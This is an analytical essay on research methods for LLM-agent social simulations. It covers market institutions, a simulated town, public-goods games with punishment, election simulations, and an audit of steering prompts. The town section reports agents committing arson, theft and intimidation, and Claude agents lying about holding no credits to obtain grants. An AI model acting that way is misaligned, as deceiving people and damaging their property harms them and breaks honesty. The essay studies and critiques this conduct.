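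The interaction between market and model is larger than the average effect of either. Of the variation among the 20 results in the table, differences between the market averages account for 32%, differences between the model averages for 22%, and combinations of market and model for the remaining 46%. Some of that 46% must be chance, because each result is an average of only ten markets. The table gives no margins of error. But chance is unlikely to explain Gemini's double-auction result, which is 35 points below the prediction. Even if each of the ten markets had captured either everything or nothing, the standard error of their average would be only about 15 points.

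### Which rankings survive a change of model

Bilateral bargaining was the worst of the five markets with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or Claude, but the second best with Gemini. The double auction was the worst with Gemini and the best with Claude, where it was 18 points ahead of the call market. A researcher who used only one of these models could have done many careful runs and still published a ranking that misled anyone using another model.

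An average over models can still depend mostly on one of them. The call market beat the double auction by an average of 17 points, but without Gemini the lead falls to about 1 point, because the double auction's lead with Claude nearly cancels the call market's lead with the two GPT models.

Some comparisons are much more reliable. The call market beat both posted-price markets and bilateral bargaining with every model. Chupilkin plausibly suggests that this is because agents in a call market only have to name a price, and the program does the matching. When an institution requires less of its agents, its results may well depend less on which model they run on, though five markets are too few to establish that.

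The ranking also depends on the measure. Although bilateral bargaining captured the smallest share of the gains, its prices were the closest to the competitive range of 65 to 70. The two posted-price markets were almost equally efficient, but in each, most of the gains went to the side that did not post prices. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices and 14.3% when buyers did.

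In other experiments, the same rule helps groups of some models and harms groups of others. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested costly punishment in a public goods game, where agents can pay to fine one another. Punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, so an average over the nine would describe few of them. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most.

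An interaction between rules and model is useful to a firm that wants rules for its own agents. The firm can choose the model and the market together, and would do well not to use Gemini 2.5 Flash in double auctions. A researcher interested in human markets has a harder problem, because when the models disagree, the table doesn't show which one people resemble.

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) studies when a new rule fixes a group's failure better than a more capable model would. It compares the gains from each against matched baselines and includes controls that disable the mechanism by which the rule is supposed to work. A similar control would help explain Gemini's results in double auctions. If they improved once every agent had a second turn, caution under the one-turn rule would be the likely cause of the weaker results.

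### One constitution, five populations

Akkil and colleagues put ten agents in a town with more than 40 locations, New York's current weather and access to real news. Each agent had a profession, such as conflict mediator or resource strategist, and an energy level that fell constantly. An agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Agents earned these mainly by describing their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant.

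The researchers ran five such towns for 15 days each. Four each used a single model, and the fifth mixed two Claude agents, two GPT-5 mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. Every town began with the same five-article constitution. A proposal supported by 70% of the agents could amend the constitution, create a tool, or add or remove a resident. A separate language model acted as town administrator and carried out the proposals that passed.

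The constitution had little to do with crime, because none of its five articles forbids violence, theft or arson. The agents' prompts and the descriptions of the tools for punching, stealing and burning stated those prohibitions, but the program didn't block the tools. The prompt also listed punching and intimidation among the ways to regain "influence", one of each agent's needs, and then added that physical violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's persona recommended physical confrontations. The crime figures therefore partly measure how each model handled contradictory instructions.

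In the following table, the data on survival and the constitutional articles come from the paper, the data on crimes from Emergence AI's own account of the experiment (*Emergence World*), and the voting figures from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour | Articles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
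| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead in about 4 days | 183 | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 | 2 | no votes | 0 |

The crime totals cover very different lengths of time. Gemini's agents committed 683 crimes over 15 days and Grok's committed 183 over about four, so both towns averaged roughly 46 a day. Gemini's total is higher because it covers more days. GPT-5 mini's agents committed almost no crimes, but they also failed to keep themselves alive.

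Some of the 98% approval rate in Claude's town may come from the way votes were counted. The figure is the share of the 332 individual votes that were in favour, though Gizmodo misreads it as the share of proposals that passed. Akkil and colleagues describe the town as a rubber stamp, although the prompt told agents not to vote for everything. But the program counted the proposer as a supporter and passed a proposal automatically once six more agents had voted for it. The 58 proposals received an average of 5.7 votes each, so voting seems to have stopped at about six. Up to three of the ten agents could have opposed every law without affecting the approval rate, provided they were slow to vote. The researchers could measure the effect of the counting rule by keeping every ballot open until all ten agents had voted.

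Claude's agents were also less honest than their crime record suggests. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag possible lies and checked the flags against the town's records. They confirmed 18 cases in Claude's town, the most of any town, in which an agent begged for a credit and claimed to have none while holding some. This count is inflated too, because the program counted a lie told to five agents as five lies. The town's 29 flags, including 11 for deliberate experiments in spreading false claims, came from about six episodes.

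### How agents behaved in mixed company

In the mixed town, most models behaved differently than they had among their own copies. Akkil and colleagues measured crimes as a share of all actions.

| Model | Town of its own | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

They call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. They conclude that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of the model alone. Emergence AI goes further, suggesting that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

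The evidence about Claude comes from a single episode. Flora, a Gemini agent, burned buildings for days, including the library and the home of Kade, a Claude agent. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from her twice. Those three acts are the only offences by either Claude agent in 8,168 actions. Kade had committed none in the all-Claude town, so the episode could show a new norm spreading, or it could show how a Claude agent reacts to a provocation that never occurred there.

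Grok's tenfold drop is more striking. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the restraining influence of calmer neighbours, which may be right. But violence in Grok's own town came in chains of retaliation, so the drop could also have come from each Grok agent having only two other Grok agents nearby, and so fewer neighbours likely to retaliate. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of jobs, since it compares all ten Grok residents of one town with the three who held particular jobs in the other. Jobs or chance clearly made a difference among the Gemini agents. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 offences in the paper's breakdown, while Anchor, the third Gemini agent, committed three. A better test would compare the same three characters across the two towns, then repeat the mixed town with the jobs reassigned.

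The counts are not fully consistent. The company reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown gives 237. The paper also attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in one place and 56 in another. The definitions may differ, since the paper includes intimidation in some counts but not others. The contrast between Claude's town and Gemini's holds despite these discrepancies, but they are larger than some of the changes the paper interprets.

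### What the town experiment can and cannot compare

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times but published one representative run per town. They report that the broad pattern was the same each time and that the numbers varied, but they don't say how many runs they did or how much the numbers varied. They state that they make no statistical claims about which model is better.

News coverage treated the experiment as a contest between models. The headline of Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called Claude the safest. Emergence AI built the platform, ran the experiment and concluded that autonomous systems need "formally verified safety architectures", which, as Gizmodo points out, the company sells. That is a reason to want an independent rerun, which the company has made easier by releasing its prompts and configuration.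 Akkil and colleagues make a good case for having the program block forbidden actions instead of relying on prompts, but the experiment doesn't show what that would have achieved, because the program let residents punch and steal in every town.

Researchers also can't use the experiment to rank constitutions, because every town started with the same one. Claude's town later added 32 articles and Grok's added none. But the models wrote those articles, so the results can't show whether Claude's town was peaceful because of its laws or passed so many laws because it was peaceful. To measure the effect of the 70% threshold, researchers would have to run the same four models under another threshold, such as a simple majority. They could also give Grok's agents the constitution that Claude's agents ended up with, to test the effect of the laws.

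### How many runs a comparison needs

The right number of runs depends on how much the runs vary and how small a difference matters. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs of the same condition and δ the smallest difference worth detecting. The usual approximation for comparing two averages is

n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

where n is the number of runs per condition. With that many, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ, using the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. If market efficiency varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points and a 10-point difference matters, each market needs 36 runs.

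Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. In an example from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which studies tests of single agents, the standard deviation is a typical 1.5 percentage points, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, while a 1-point improvement takes 36. Results probably vary far more between runs of a simulated society, because one early theft can set off a feud. *The Energy Society* (2026), which studies cooperation among agents that must earn energy to survive, used five seeds per setting, found large variation between runs and warned against relying on small differences. By the formula, the smallest difference that can be detected reliably is about 1.8 standard deviations with five runs and about 1.3 with Chupilkin's ten.

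To show that a rule helps one model more than another, a researcher has to estimate a difference between two differences, the rule's effect in each model. Detecting this interaction takes twice as many runs per condition as detecting an effect of the same size in one model, and it requires four conditions instead of two.

Running both rules on the same seeds can reduce the number of runs needed, because analysing the difference within each matched pair cancels out whatever makes both runs go well or badly. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) compared two versions of a simulation this way on three measures. It calculates that about 16 matched configurations would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.90 standard deviations of the paired differences, after a correction for testing three measures. Detecting an effect half that size would take more than 50.

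A few runs are enough to detect a very large effect. If all four runs under one constitution survived and all four under another collapsed, a split that extreme would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Akkil and colleagues may therefore have run enough towns to show that Grok's collapse and Claude's survival were not due to chance, but readers need the result of every run to judge. Three collapses in three runs would be compatible with a true collapse rate as low as 37%.

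When some runs of a simulated society thrive and others die out, the average can describe an outcome that occurred in none of them. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on single runs. The simulated parliament has the same weakness, as its settings file lists only one seed per condition. The 2025 paper ran its simulation of an online technology forum 30 times with different seeds and treats the variation between runs as part of the result. For a simulated town, that would mean reporting how many runs collapsed and when, as well as the average number of survivors.

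### Why ten agents are not ten observations

The 332 votes in Claude's town are weaker evidence than 332 independent votes would be, because the voters lived in the same town, read the same noticeboard and reacted to the same laws. If an early proposal had divided them, many later votes would have gone differently too.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting such observations separately. In its example, a network simulation sends a million packets in one run, which gives a million observations of one experimental unit. The remedy is to find the level at which the program draws fresh random conditions, usually the seed, and reduce each run to one number before doing any statistics. Claude's 332 votes become a single figure, 98%, and a second figure requires another run of the town.

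When a claim is about language models in general, the unit of observation changes again, to the model. Another hundred runs with Gemini would measure Gemini more precisely but would not show how other models behave. For the claim that call markets work better than bilateral bargaining for language-model agents, Chupilkin therefore has four observations. The call market did better with all four models. If the two markets worked equally well, the same one would do better with all four about one time in eight, which is too often to rule out chance. With six models, this would happen one time in 32, which meets the usual 5% standard. Even six would be weaker evidence if several came from one company, as two of Chupilkin's four do, because related models may behave alike.

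Once each model has enough runs to give a stable result, a fixed budget is therefore often better spent on more models than on more runs of the same ones.

### Results for particular versions

GPT-5 mini is the only model used in both studies. In Chupilkin's markets, it was the second most efficient trader on average. In Emergence World, its agents died within a week without casting a vote. A trader in the market made one short decision at a time and got the rules and its own costs in the prompt. A resident of the town had to choose among more than 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places, and remember to recharge. Sound experiments could therefore show GPT-5 mini to be either competent or passive, depending on the task.

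Results are also specific to a model's version, which its name doesn't always identify. Of the four model names in Chupilkin's records, only Claude's includes a release date. Akkil and colleagues used a preview version of Gemini and chose cheaper models over the companies' best ones to limit the cost of 15-day runs. They warn that exact reruns will be possible only while the companies offer those versions.

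The project page for Emergence AI's *Emergence World* announced a second season with newer models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and GPT 5.4. If Grok's town survives this time, the new model will be the obvious explanation only if the prompts, tools and constitution stay the same. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeats the double auctions that the economist Vernon Smith ran with human traders in 1962, using models from several families and levels of capability. It can test whether other models struggle in a double auction as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but not whether newer models would change the ranking of Chupilkin's five markets, because it uses only one of them.

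A firm that has chosen a rule for its agents should therefore repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model. Chupilkin's five markets, at ten runs each, would require 50 runs per new model. Ideally, the firm would also rerun the old model at the same time, while the provider still offers it, so that a change in the test can't explain a change in the ranking.

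## How simulated groups compare with human groups

Testing more models shows how much a result depends on the model, but not which model, if any, behaves like people. Comparing agents with opinion polls helps only a little, because the comparison covers just one set of rules. The strongest available check is to run agents through an experiment in which human groups lived under different rules. If the agents resemble people, they should reach similar averages and also respond to a change of rules as people did.

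### Joining the group that punishes

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment of this kind in *Science* in 2006. Gürerk's dissertation, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007), gives the details. Eighty-four people played in seven groups of twelve for 30 rounds. In each round, every player joined one of two communities, received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into that community's common pot. As in Seyedin and colleagues' game, the program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the community's members. In a community of twelve, a player got back about 0.13 tokens for each token she gave.

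Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In one community, players kept them. In the other, players could spend them on rewarding or punishing fellow members after seeing what each had given. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

In the first round, only 36.9% of players chose the community with sanctions. They gave more than the others (12.7 tokens against 7.3) but earned less, because some of them punished low contributors heavily. From the start, about one player in eight gave at least 15 tokens and also punished others. From the fifth round, high contributors in the community with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the one without, and players began to switch to it. By the last round, 92.9% had joined the community with sanctions, and its members gave an average of 19.4 tokens.

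Over the whole experiment, players spent 1.66 tokens on punishment for every token they spent on rewards. For each punishment token a player received, her next contribution rose by about 0.44 tokens, but rewards had no clear effect.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The main results met all its criteria for a successful replication in five cities and were weaker in Oxford and Warsaw. In the last round, contributions in the community with sanctions ranged from 10.7 tokens in Valencia to 19.8 in Zurich. More than half the players in every city chose that community in the first round, so the early reluctance seen in the original experiment did not reappear. But punishment raised later contributions in all seven cities. The response to punishment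 is therefore a better test of agents than the exact number of tokens given, which varies widely between human groups.

### The same game with agents

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted the game for groups of seven agents playing 15 rounds. The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw everyone's recent choices without names. The researchers compared ordinary models with models built for extended reasoning, and ran most models five times.

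| | Average contribution | Chose the community with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
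| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

Like people, nearly all of the Llama agents ended up in the community with sanctions. The agents gave an average of 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people gave while they were in that community. Across both communities, people gave an average of about 9.3 tokens in the first round and 18 in the last, so their overall average must have been lower than 18.3.

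People moved gradually to the community with sanctions, but almost every Llama agent must have chosen it from the first round. Seven agents playing 15 rounds in five runs make 525 choices, and 99.6% of those is 523. The 2006 players had to discover the community's advantages, and a minority paid for the punishment that made it work. When Gürerk later told new players how earlier groups had fared, they joined a punishing community more readily. The Llama agents behaved more like these informed players, and their training data may have included the published experiment.

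The agents also enforced cooperation differently once they were in the community. Agents from every model rewarded more than they punished, and Llama's agents gave about 17 rewards for each punishment. A reward in this game moves a token from one player to another, while each punishment token removes four tokens in total from the two players involved. Without any punishment, a Llama agent giving 18.7 tokens would have earned about 51.2 per round. The actual average was 46.8, which suggests roughly one punishment token per agent per round. If the reported ratio counts tokens, each agent was also giving about 18 of its 20 extra tokens as rewards, so the agents were mostly exchanging tokens with one another.

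Most of the reasoning models cooperated less. The o1-mini agents gradually left the community with sanctions, and their contributions collapsed. At low or medium reasoning effort, the o3-mini agents' contributions settled at about half of their tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the agents' stated reasons. Agents in groups whose contributions collapsed were more likely to cite free-riding or the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Without sanctions, the equilibrium in this game is for everyone to contribute nothing.

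The researchers conclude that better reasoning does not bring better cooperation and may undermine it. The evidence that it undermines cooperation is mixed. All the reasoning models were OpenAI models from early 2025 or before, and o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini had only one run each. With o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, but earnings fell. At high effort, the agents averaged about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had given, rewarded or punished.

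### What happens without punishment

The difference in enforcement matters a great deal for predicting what happens under another rule, though little for describing the original game. There is human evidence on this too. In a second experiment, Gürerk had 168 people choose between a community without sanctions and one that allowed only punishment for some groups and only rewards for others.

| | Only punishment | Only rewards |
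|---|---|---|
| Joined the community with sanctions in round 1 | 31.2% | 76.4% |
| Average contribution there in round 1 | 13.2 | 7.9 |
| Average contribution there in round 30 | 20.0 | 7.0 |

People initially preferred rewards, but rewards did not sustain cooperation. Cooperators mostly rewarded each other, which gave free-riders little reason to change. Removing rewards from the original game therefore did not harm cooperation, but removing punishment ruined it.

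The Llama results alone would badly mislead a reformer who wanted to know whether a human community could manage without punishment. The agents hardly punished anyone, so removing punishment would probably change their behaviour very little. The reformer would wrongly conclude that rewards are enough for people, and the close match between 18.7 and 18.3 tokens would make that conclusion look well supported. Running Llama agents through Gürerk's two versions would show whether removing punishment really has so little effect on them.

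A company planning to use Llama agents could run the same test. If its agents cooperate under a rewards-only scheme, it doesn't need to add punishment just because human groups need it. But it should also test a group that includes a persistent free-rider. Llama agents that cooperate with copies of themselves might keep rewarding each other while an o1-mini agent free-rides on their contributions.

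### Players who don't adjust

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) offers one explanation for such differences. It is easiest to see in a guessing game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player ignores the others and might guess 50. A level-1 player expects the others to guess 50 and picks 33.3, a level-2 player picks 22.2, and so on towards zero. Human groups contain a mixture of levels, and their average guess was about 37 in a well-known experiment from 1995.

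Teo argues that a language model learns a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game during training and does not revise it during play. The study used six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In the guessing game, each size gave mostly one or two answers, and the largest answered 44.4 nearly every time. This game offers only weak evidence for Teo's other claim, that larger models reason at higher levels. The pattern appears only when two of the six sizes are left out, and the remaining four would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24.

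The evidence that the models don't adjust is stronger. Teo had groups of four play a ten-round game in which each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player. In the human version, people began by giving about half their tokens, and their contributions then fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Yet when Teo asked the largest model in a single prompt how much it would give for a given contribution from the others, its answers rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token the others gave, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. A researcher who checked only these one-off answers would have missed the failure to match people over ten rounds.

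Teo also added punishment. It raised people's final-round contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2, but lowered those of models of every size, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens. Models of three of the six sizes tended to punish agents that had given more. People sometimes do this too, as Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter document in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, possibly because punished free-riders retaliate against those who cooperate. Teo found no sign of retaliation among the agents. Agents punished in one round were hardly more or less likely to punish in the next.

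A simulation with these models would predict that introducing punishment slightly reduces cooperation, whereas in the human experiments punishment restored it. The models are small, a few generations old and all from one family, so newer ones may fail differently. When Teo told the largest Qwen model that it was in the final round, it almost always gave its usual amount, whereas people give somewhat less. But Teo also cites a benchmark by Affonso (2026) in which 25 models stopped cooperating altogether in the last round. The study cannot show what happens inside the models, so the idea that they retrieve a level of giving from training is only one interpretation of their behaviour.

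### Human experiments with votes

The players in Gürerk's experiment chose an institution by moving to it. Two other human experiments would make good benchmarks for simulations in which agents vote.

In *Cooperating with the Future* (Hauser et al., 2014), groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, and each person could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, later groups got nothing. Without a vote, a minority of greedy players usually exhausted the pool. When the groups voted, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median, or middle, proposal. Suppose three players want 10 units and two want 20. Without a vote, they take 70 and exhaust the pool, but under the median rule each gets 10 and the pool refills. Voting preserved the pool in the experiment, but only when the result was binding on everyone.

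The median rule works because the greedy players are a minority. If five copies of one model all propose 15 units, the median is also 15, so voting changes nothing and the pool is lost. An experiment with agents should therefore report how much individual proposals vary, as well as whether the pool survives.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested whether people respond differently to a rule because they chose it. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma and voted on whether to change the payoffs so that betraying a cooperative partner no longer paid. A computer then randomly either followed the vote or overrode it and imposed an outcome. The researchers could then compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same rule, but differed in whether their group or the computer had chosen it. The new payoffs raised cooperation more when the group had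 chosen them.

Without the random override, groups that adopted the rule might have cooperated more simply because they contained more cooperative people. The experiment would be easy to repeat with agents, since the program already controls which rule takes effect. If agents cooperated equally under chosen and imposed rules, simulations would tend to underestimate what human groups gain from voting on their own rules.

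The closest agent experiments do not replicate these human studies. Rehm's agents could vote for catch limits that bound the whole group, but they voted by majority on written laws, and the experiment had no human comparison group. Seyedin and colleagues compared elected managers with fixed ones but did not randomly override an election. Human studies of voting between different kinds of sanctions offer further benchmarks, including two that Lo Iacono and colleagues mention, by Sutter and co-workers (2010) and Markussen and co-workers (2014).

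### Elections with known results

Many researchers test simulated voters against a real election instead. For *FlockVote*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) created 1,000 agents for each of seven swing states in the 2024 American presidential election. Each agent had a summary of the candidates' positions on three issues and a demographic profile that included age, occupation and religion. In the simulation, Donald Trump won six of the seven states, and Kamala Harris won Nevada by 0.17 percentage points.

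Six correct predictions out of seven is less impressive than it sounds, because Trump won all seven states and a model that leaned slightly towards him everywhere would have scored just as well. The result also depended on the model. Zhou and colleagues used the April 2024 version of Qwen-Max, a choice they call "fortuitous". When they gave six models the same neutral information about Georgia, four, including the September version of Qwen-Max, put Harris ahead. But in Pennsylvania, every model they tested put Trump ahead.

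Small changes to the prompt had large effects even when the model stayed the same. Harris's simulated support in Pennsylvania ranged from 36.2% to 58.6% across eight neutral versions of the background information. The order of the candidates in the answer form also mattered. One agent gave a probability of 0.3 to whichever candidate was listed first and 0.5 to the other.

An earlier simulation of the 2020 election, *ElectionSim* by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), matched the winner in 47 of 51 contests (the fifty states and Washington, D.C.). Only five states switched parties from 2016, so predicting the 2016 winning party in every contest would have been right 46 times. *ElectionSim* also built its voters from tweets posted throughout 2020, including the weeks after the election, so some agents' profiles may have contained reactions to the result.

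In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, Kang (2026) examined where such simulations go wrong. Each run used 5,000 agents with characteristics drawn from the South Korean census and political leanings drawn from surveys. The main model, Qwen3-30B, predicted the winner in all three presidential elections but the wrong party in both parliamentary elections. Its predicted vote shares were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points.

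In Kang's first version, 97% of moderate agents voted for progressive candidates. Moderates are almost half of the electorate, so this would have made a conservative victory nearly impossible. Kang rewrote the prompts to name the parties each side favoured and to tell moderates that they had voted for both camps before. The error fell sharply, but part of the improvement came from telling the agents how people like them vote.

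The bias also varied by model. In the 2025 election, Qwen3 overestimated the progressive winner by 11.8 points, while EXAONE, a Korean model, erred by 17.2 points in the conservatives' favour.

Picking the winner was a poor test of the simulation. Kang compared the full system with a plain prompt that told the model to pretend to be a Korean voter, using two models and five elections. Each approach picked the winner seven times out of ten, but the plain prompt's vote shares were off by 36.8 points on average and the full system's by 7.1. Kang calls the plain prompt "right for the wrong reason" because it usually predicted a progressive landslide and progressives often won.

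In the 2017 election, the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo won 21.4% of the real vote but only 0.9% of the simulated vote. Kang then kept the voters and the voting rule the same but changed the description of the race to list Ahn first, cover his promises as fully as those of the two leading candidates, and present the election as a three-way contest. Ahn's simulated share rose to 18.8%. Without this check, a researcher could easily have mistaken his low share in the first simulation for the result of strategic voting.

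### Why an old election cannot test a new rule

A simulation can reproduce an election using only the current correlation between voters' characteristics and their votes. It can learn that older voters in a region support the conservatives without representing why they do or what would make them stop. A new voting rule may change that correlation through the psychological effect that Duverger described. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument in 1976 about economic models, whose relationships can break down under a new policy because people adjust to it.

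Comparing a simulation with more elections under the same rule doesn't solve this problem. South Korea elected its president by single-round plurality voting in 2017, 2022 and 2025. Even if a simulation reproduced all three results perfectly, the comparison would not show how Koreans would vote if the country introduced a runoff.

Researchers can also use a known election result to correct a simulation, which they can't do for a new rule. Both of Kang's descriptions of the 2017 race used information that was public before the election. One left Ahn with almost no votes and the other nearly matched his real share, but researchers can tell which to trust only because they know the real result. Someone simulating a runoff, which Korea has never held, would have to choose a description without a result to check it against, and the choice could decide who reaches the second round.

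A fair test of a simulation would be whether it can predict the difference between two rules. Researchers could adjust the agents until they matched human behaviour under one rule, fix the prompts and the model, and then predict behaviour under the other before looking at the human results. Brazil's mayoral elections, with their cutoff at 200,000 voters, would allow this, as would Gürerk's experiments. In the latter, researchers could fit the agents to the game with both punishment and rewards, then check whether the simulation predicts that people give 20 tokens with only punishment and 7 with only rewards.

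## When agents recognise the experiment or are told how to behave

One drawback of using Gürerk's experiments to test language models is that the results are public. A model trained on those results could predict that people give 20 tokens under punishment and 7 under rewards without resembling people in any other way. An agent can also match human behaviour only because its prompt describes the behaviour the researcher expects.

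Psychologists have long worried about both problems with human participants. In a 1959 study of hypnosis, Martin Orne found that the effect of interest appeared only in subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) measures how common these problems are in simulations with language models. It audits 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026, and repeats five of the experiments.

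### Six criteria

The name stands for the six criteria that the auditors applied.

| Criterion | What it requires | What counted as a pass | Studies that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or ways of thinking | Agents have at least one kind of personal detail, such as a role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents say or do | One agent's output affects another, directly or through a shared environment | 92.6% |
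| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | There are several rounds, and agents retain something from earlier ones | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts give only the situation and the possible actions | Fewer than three of six language models found steering instructions | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents don't know the hypothesis or the design | Fewer than three of six language models identified the experiment | 37.7% |
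| Realism | Claims about people rest on human data | The researchers compared their results with human data | 36.1% |

The first three tests are easy to pass, since a role label counts as a profile. The realism test requires a comparison with human data but not a good match, so a study could pass even if its agents behave nothing like people.

To test unawareness, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They then told the models to forget the instructions, work out what the experiment was and name the phenomenon under study. The models identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases. To test minimal control, the same models read the instructions and the study's goal, and looked for anything that steered agents towards that goal. They flagged 50.6% of the instructions.

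91.1% of the studies failed at least one criterion. Only 14 studies passed all six, and the rest didn't publish enough information to classify. The 91.1% is less informative than the separate rates, because more than half of the studies failed each of the last three tests. Even if those failures were unrelated, only about 6% of studies would pass all three. The auditors excluded missing information from the rates and regard them as upper bounds, since studies that don't publish their prompts probably do worse.

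### Why a fishery is easier to recognise than a referendum

Four of the audit's 28 subject areas are particularly relevant to simulated politics. The percentages are the shares of studies that passed.

| | Studies | Minimal control | Unawareness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods and commons | 28 | 57.9% | 10.5% | 29.6% |
| Group deliberation and collective choice | 22 | 52.9% | 70.6% | 47.6% |
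| Norms, institutions and culture | 27 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 24.0% |
| Open-ended societies | 10 | 37.5% | 87.5% | 0% |

These are small samples. The 10.5% for public goods and commons must be 2 of the 19 studies with usable prompts, and the 24.0% for norms and institutions must be 6 of 25. Still, the low score for commons games makes sense, because a fishery that collapses if everyone takes too much is a textbook problem, and textbooks are in the models' training data. Studies of deliberation and voting did much better, probably because scenarios such as a referendum on bus fares are not standard experiments.

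Agents that recognise a commons experiment could cooperate more or less than they otherwise would. An agent may take less from a shared resource because it knows the tragedy of the commons is a lesson about overuse, or it may recognise a public goods game and play the selfish equilibrium from the textbook, as some of the reasoning models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

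The distortion may not cancel out when a researcher compares two institutions. For example, a game with a punishment stage looks more like a famous experiment than the same game without one, so adding punishment may change whether the agents recognise the experiment as well as what they can do to one another.

None of the open-ended societies (the audit's example is Smallville) passed the realism test. They did well on unawareness, probably because they have no single hypothesis for a model to guess.

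### An instruction to show bias

One experiment the auditors repeated was a simulation of fake news from Liu and co-workers' *From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2024). In the new version, 30 agents running on GPT-3.5 had different names, ages and personalities, and two began with a false story. In each of 20 rounds, every agent talked to three others, summarised what it had heard and recorded whether it believed the story. The auditors ran the simulation three times for each of six stories.

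The original prompt told agents that humans often show confirmation bias and that they should do the same, by favouring information that fits their existing beliefs. With this instruction, an average of 56% of agents believed the story at the end. When the auditors removed only this instruction, the figure fell to 33%. A gap of 16 points remained when they reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, so the result doesn't depend on one exact wording.

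The agents' reasoning helps explain the difference. Agents given the instruction repeated it word for word and endorsed the story. Agents without it often asked for independent verification or relied on what they already knew. For example, they used basic geography to reject a story about hurricanes at the equator.

The auditors overstate the result when they write that the convergence of beliefs "largely collapsed". The story still spread, from two believers to about ten. Their statistics are also inconsistent, because the reported t-statistic implies a p-value below 0.001 but they give 0.011. Chance is an unlikely explanation with either value.

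It is also unclear why the instruction had this effect. Most agents had never believed the story, so confirmation bias should have made them harder to persuade. Perhaps the instruction prompted the models to play a gullible human. If so, a researcher can't predict the effect of a steering instruction from its literal meaning, and has to compare runs with and without it.

### Charters are instructions too

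The audit distinguishes steering instructions from necessary ones. An instruction is steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. In the village with the bridge, "vote yes or no" is necessary because the program has to count the votes, while "Put the village before yourself" is steering.

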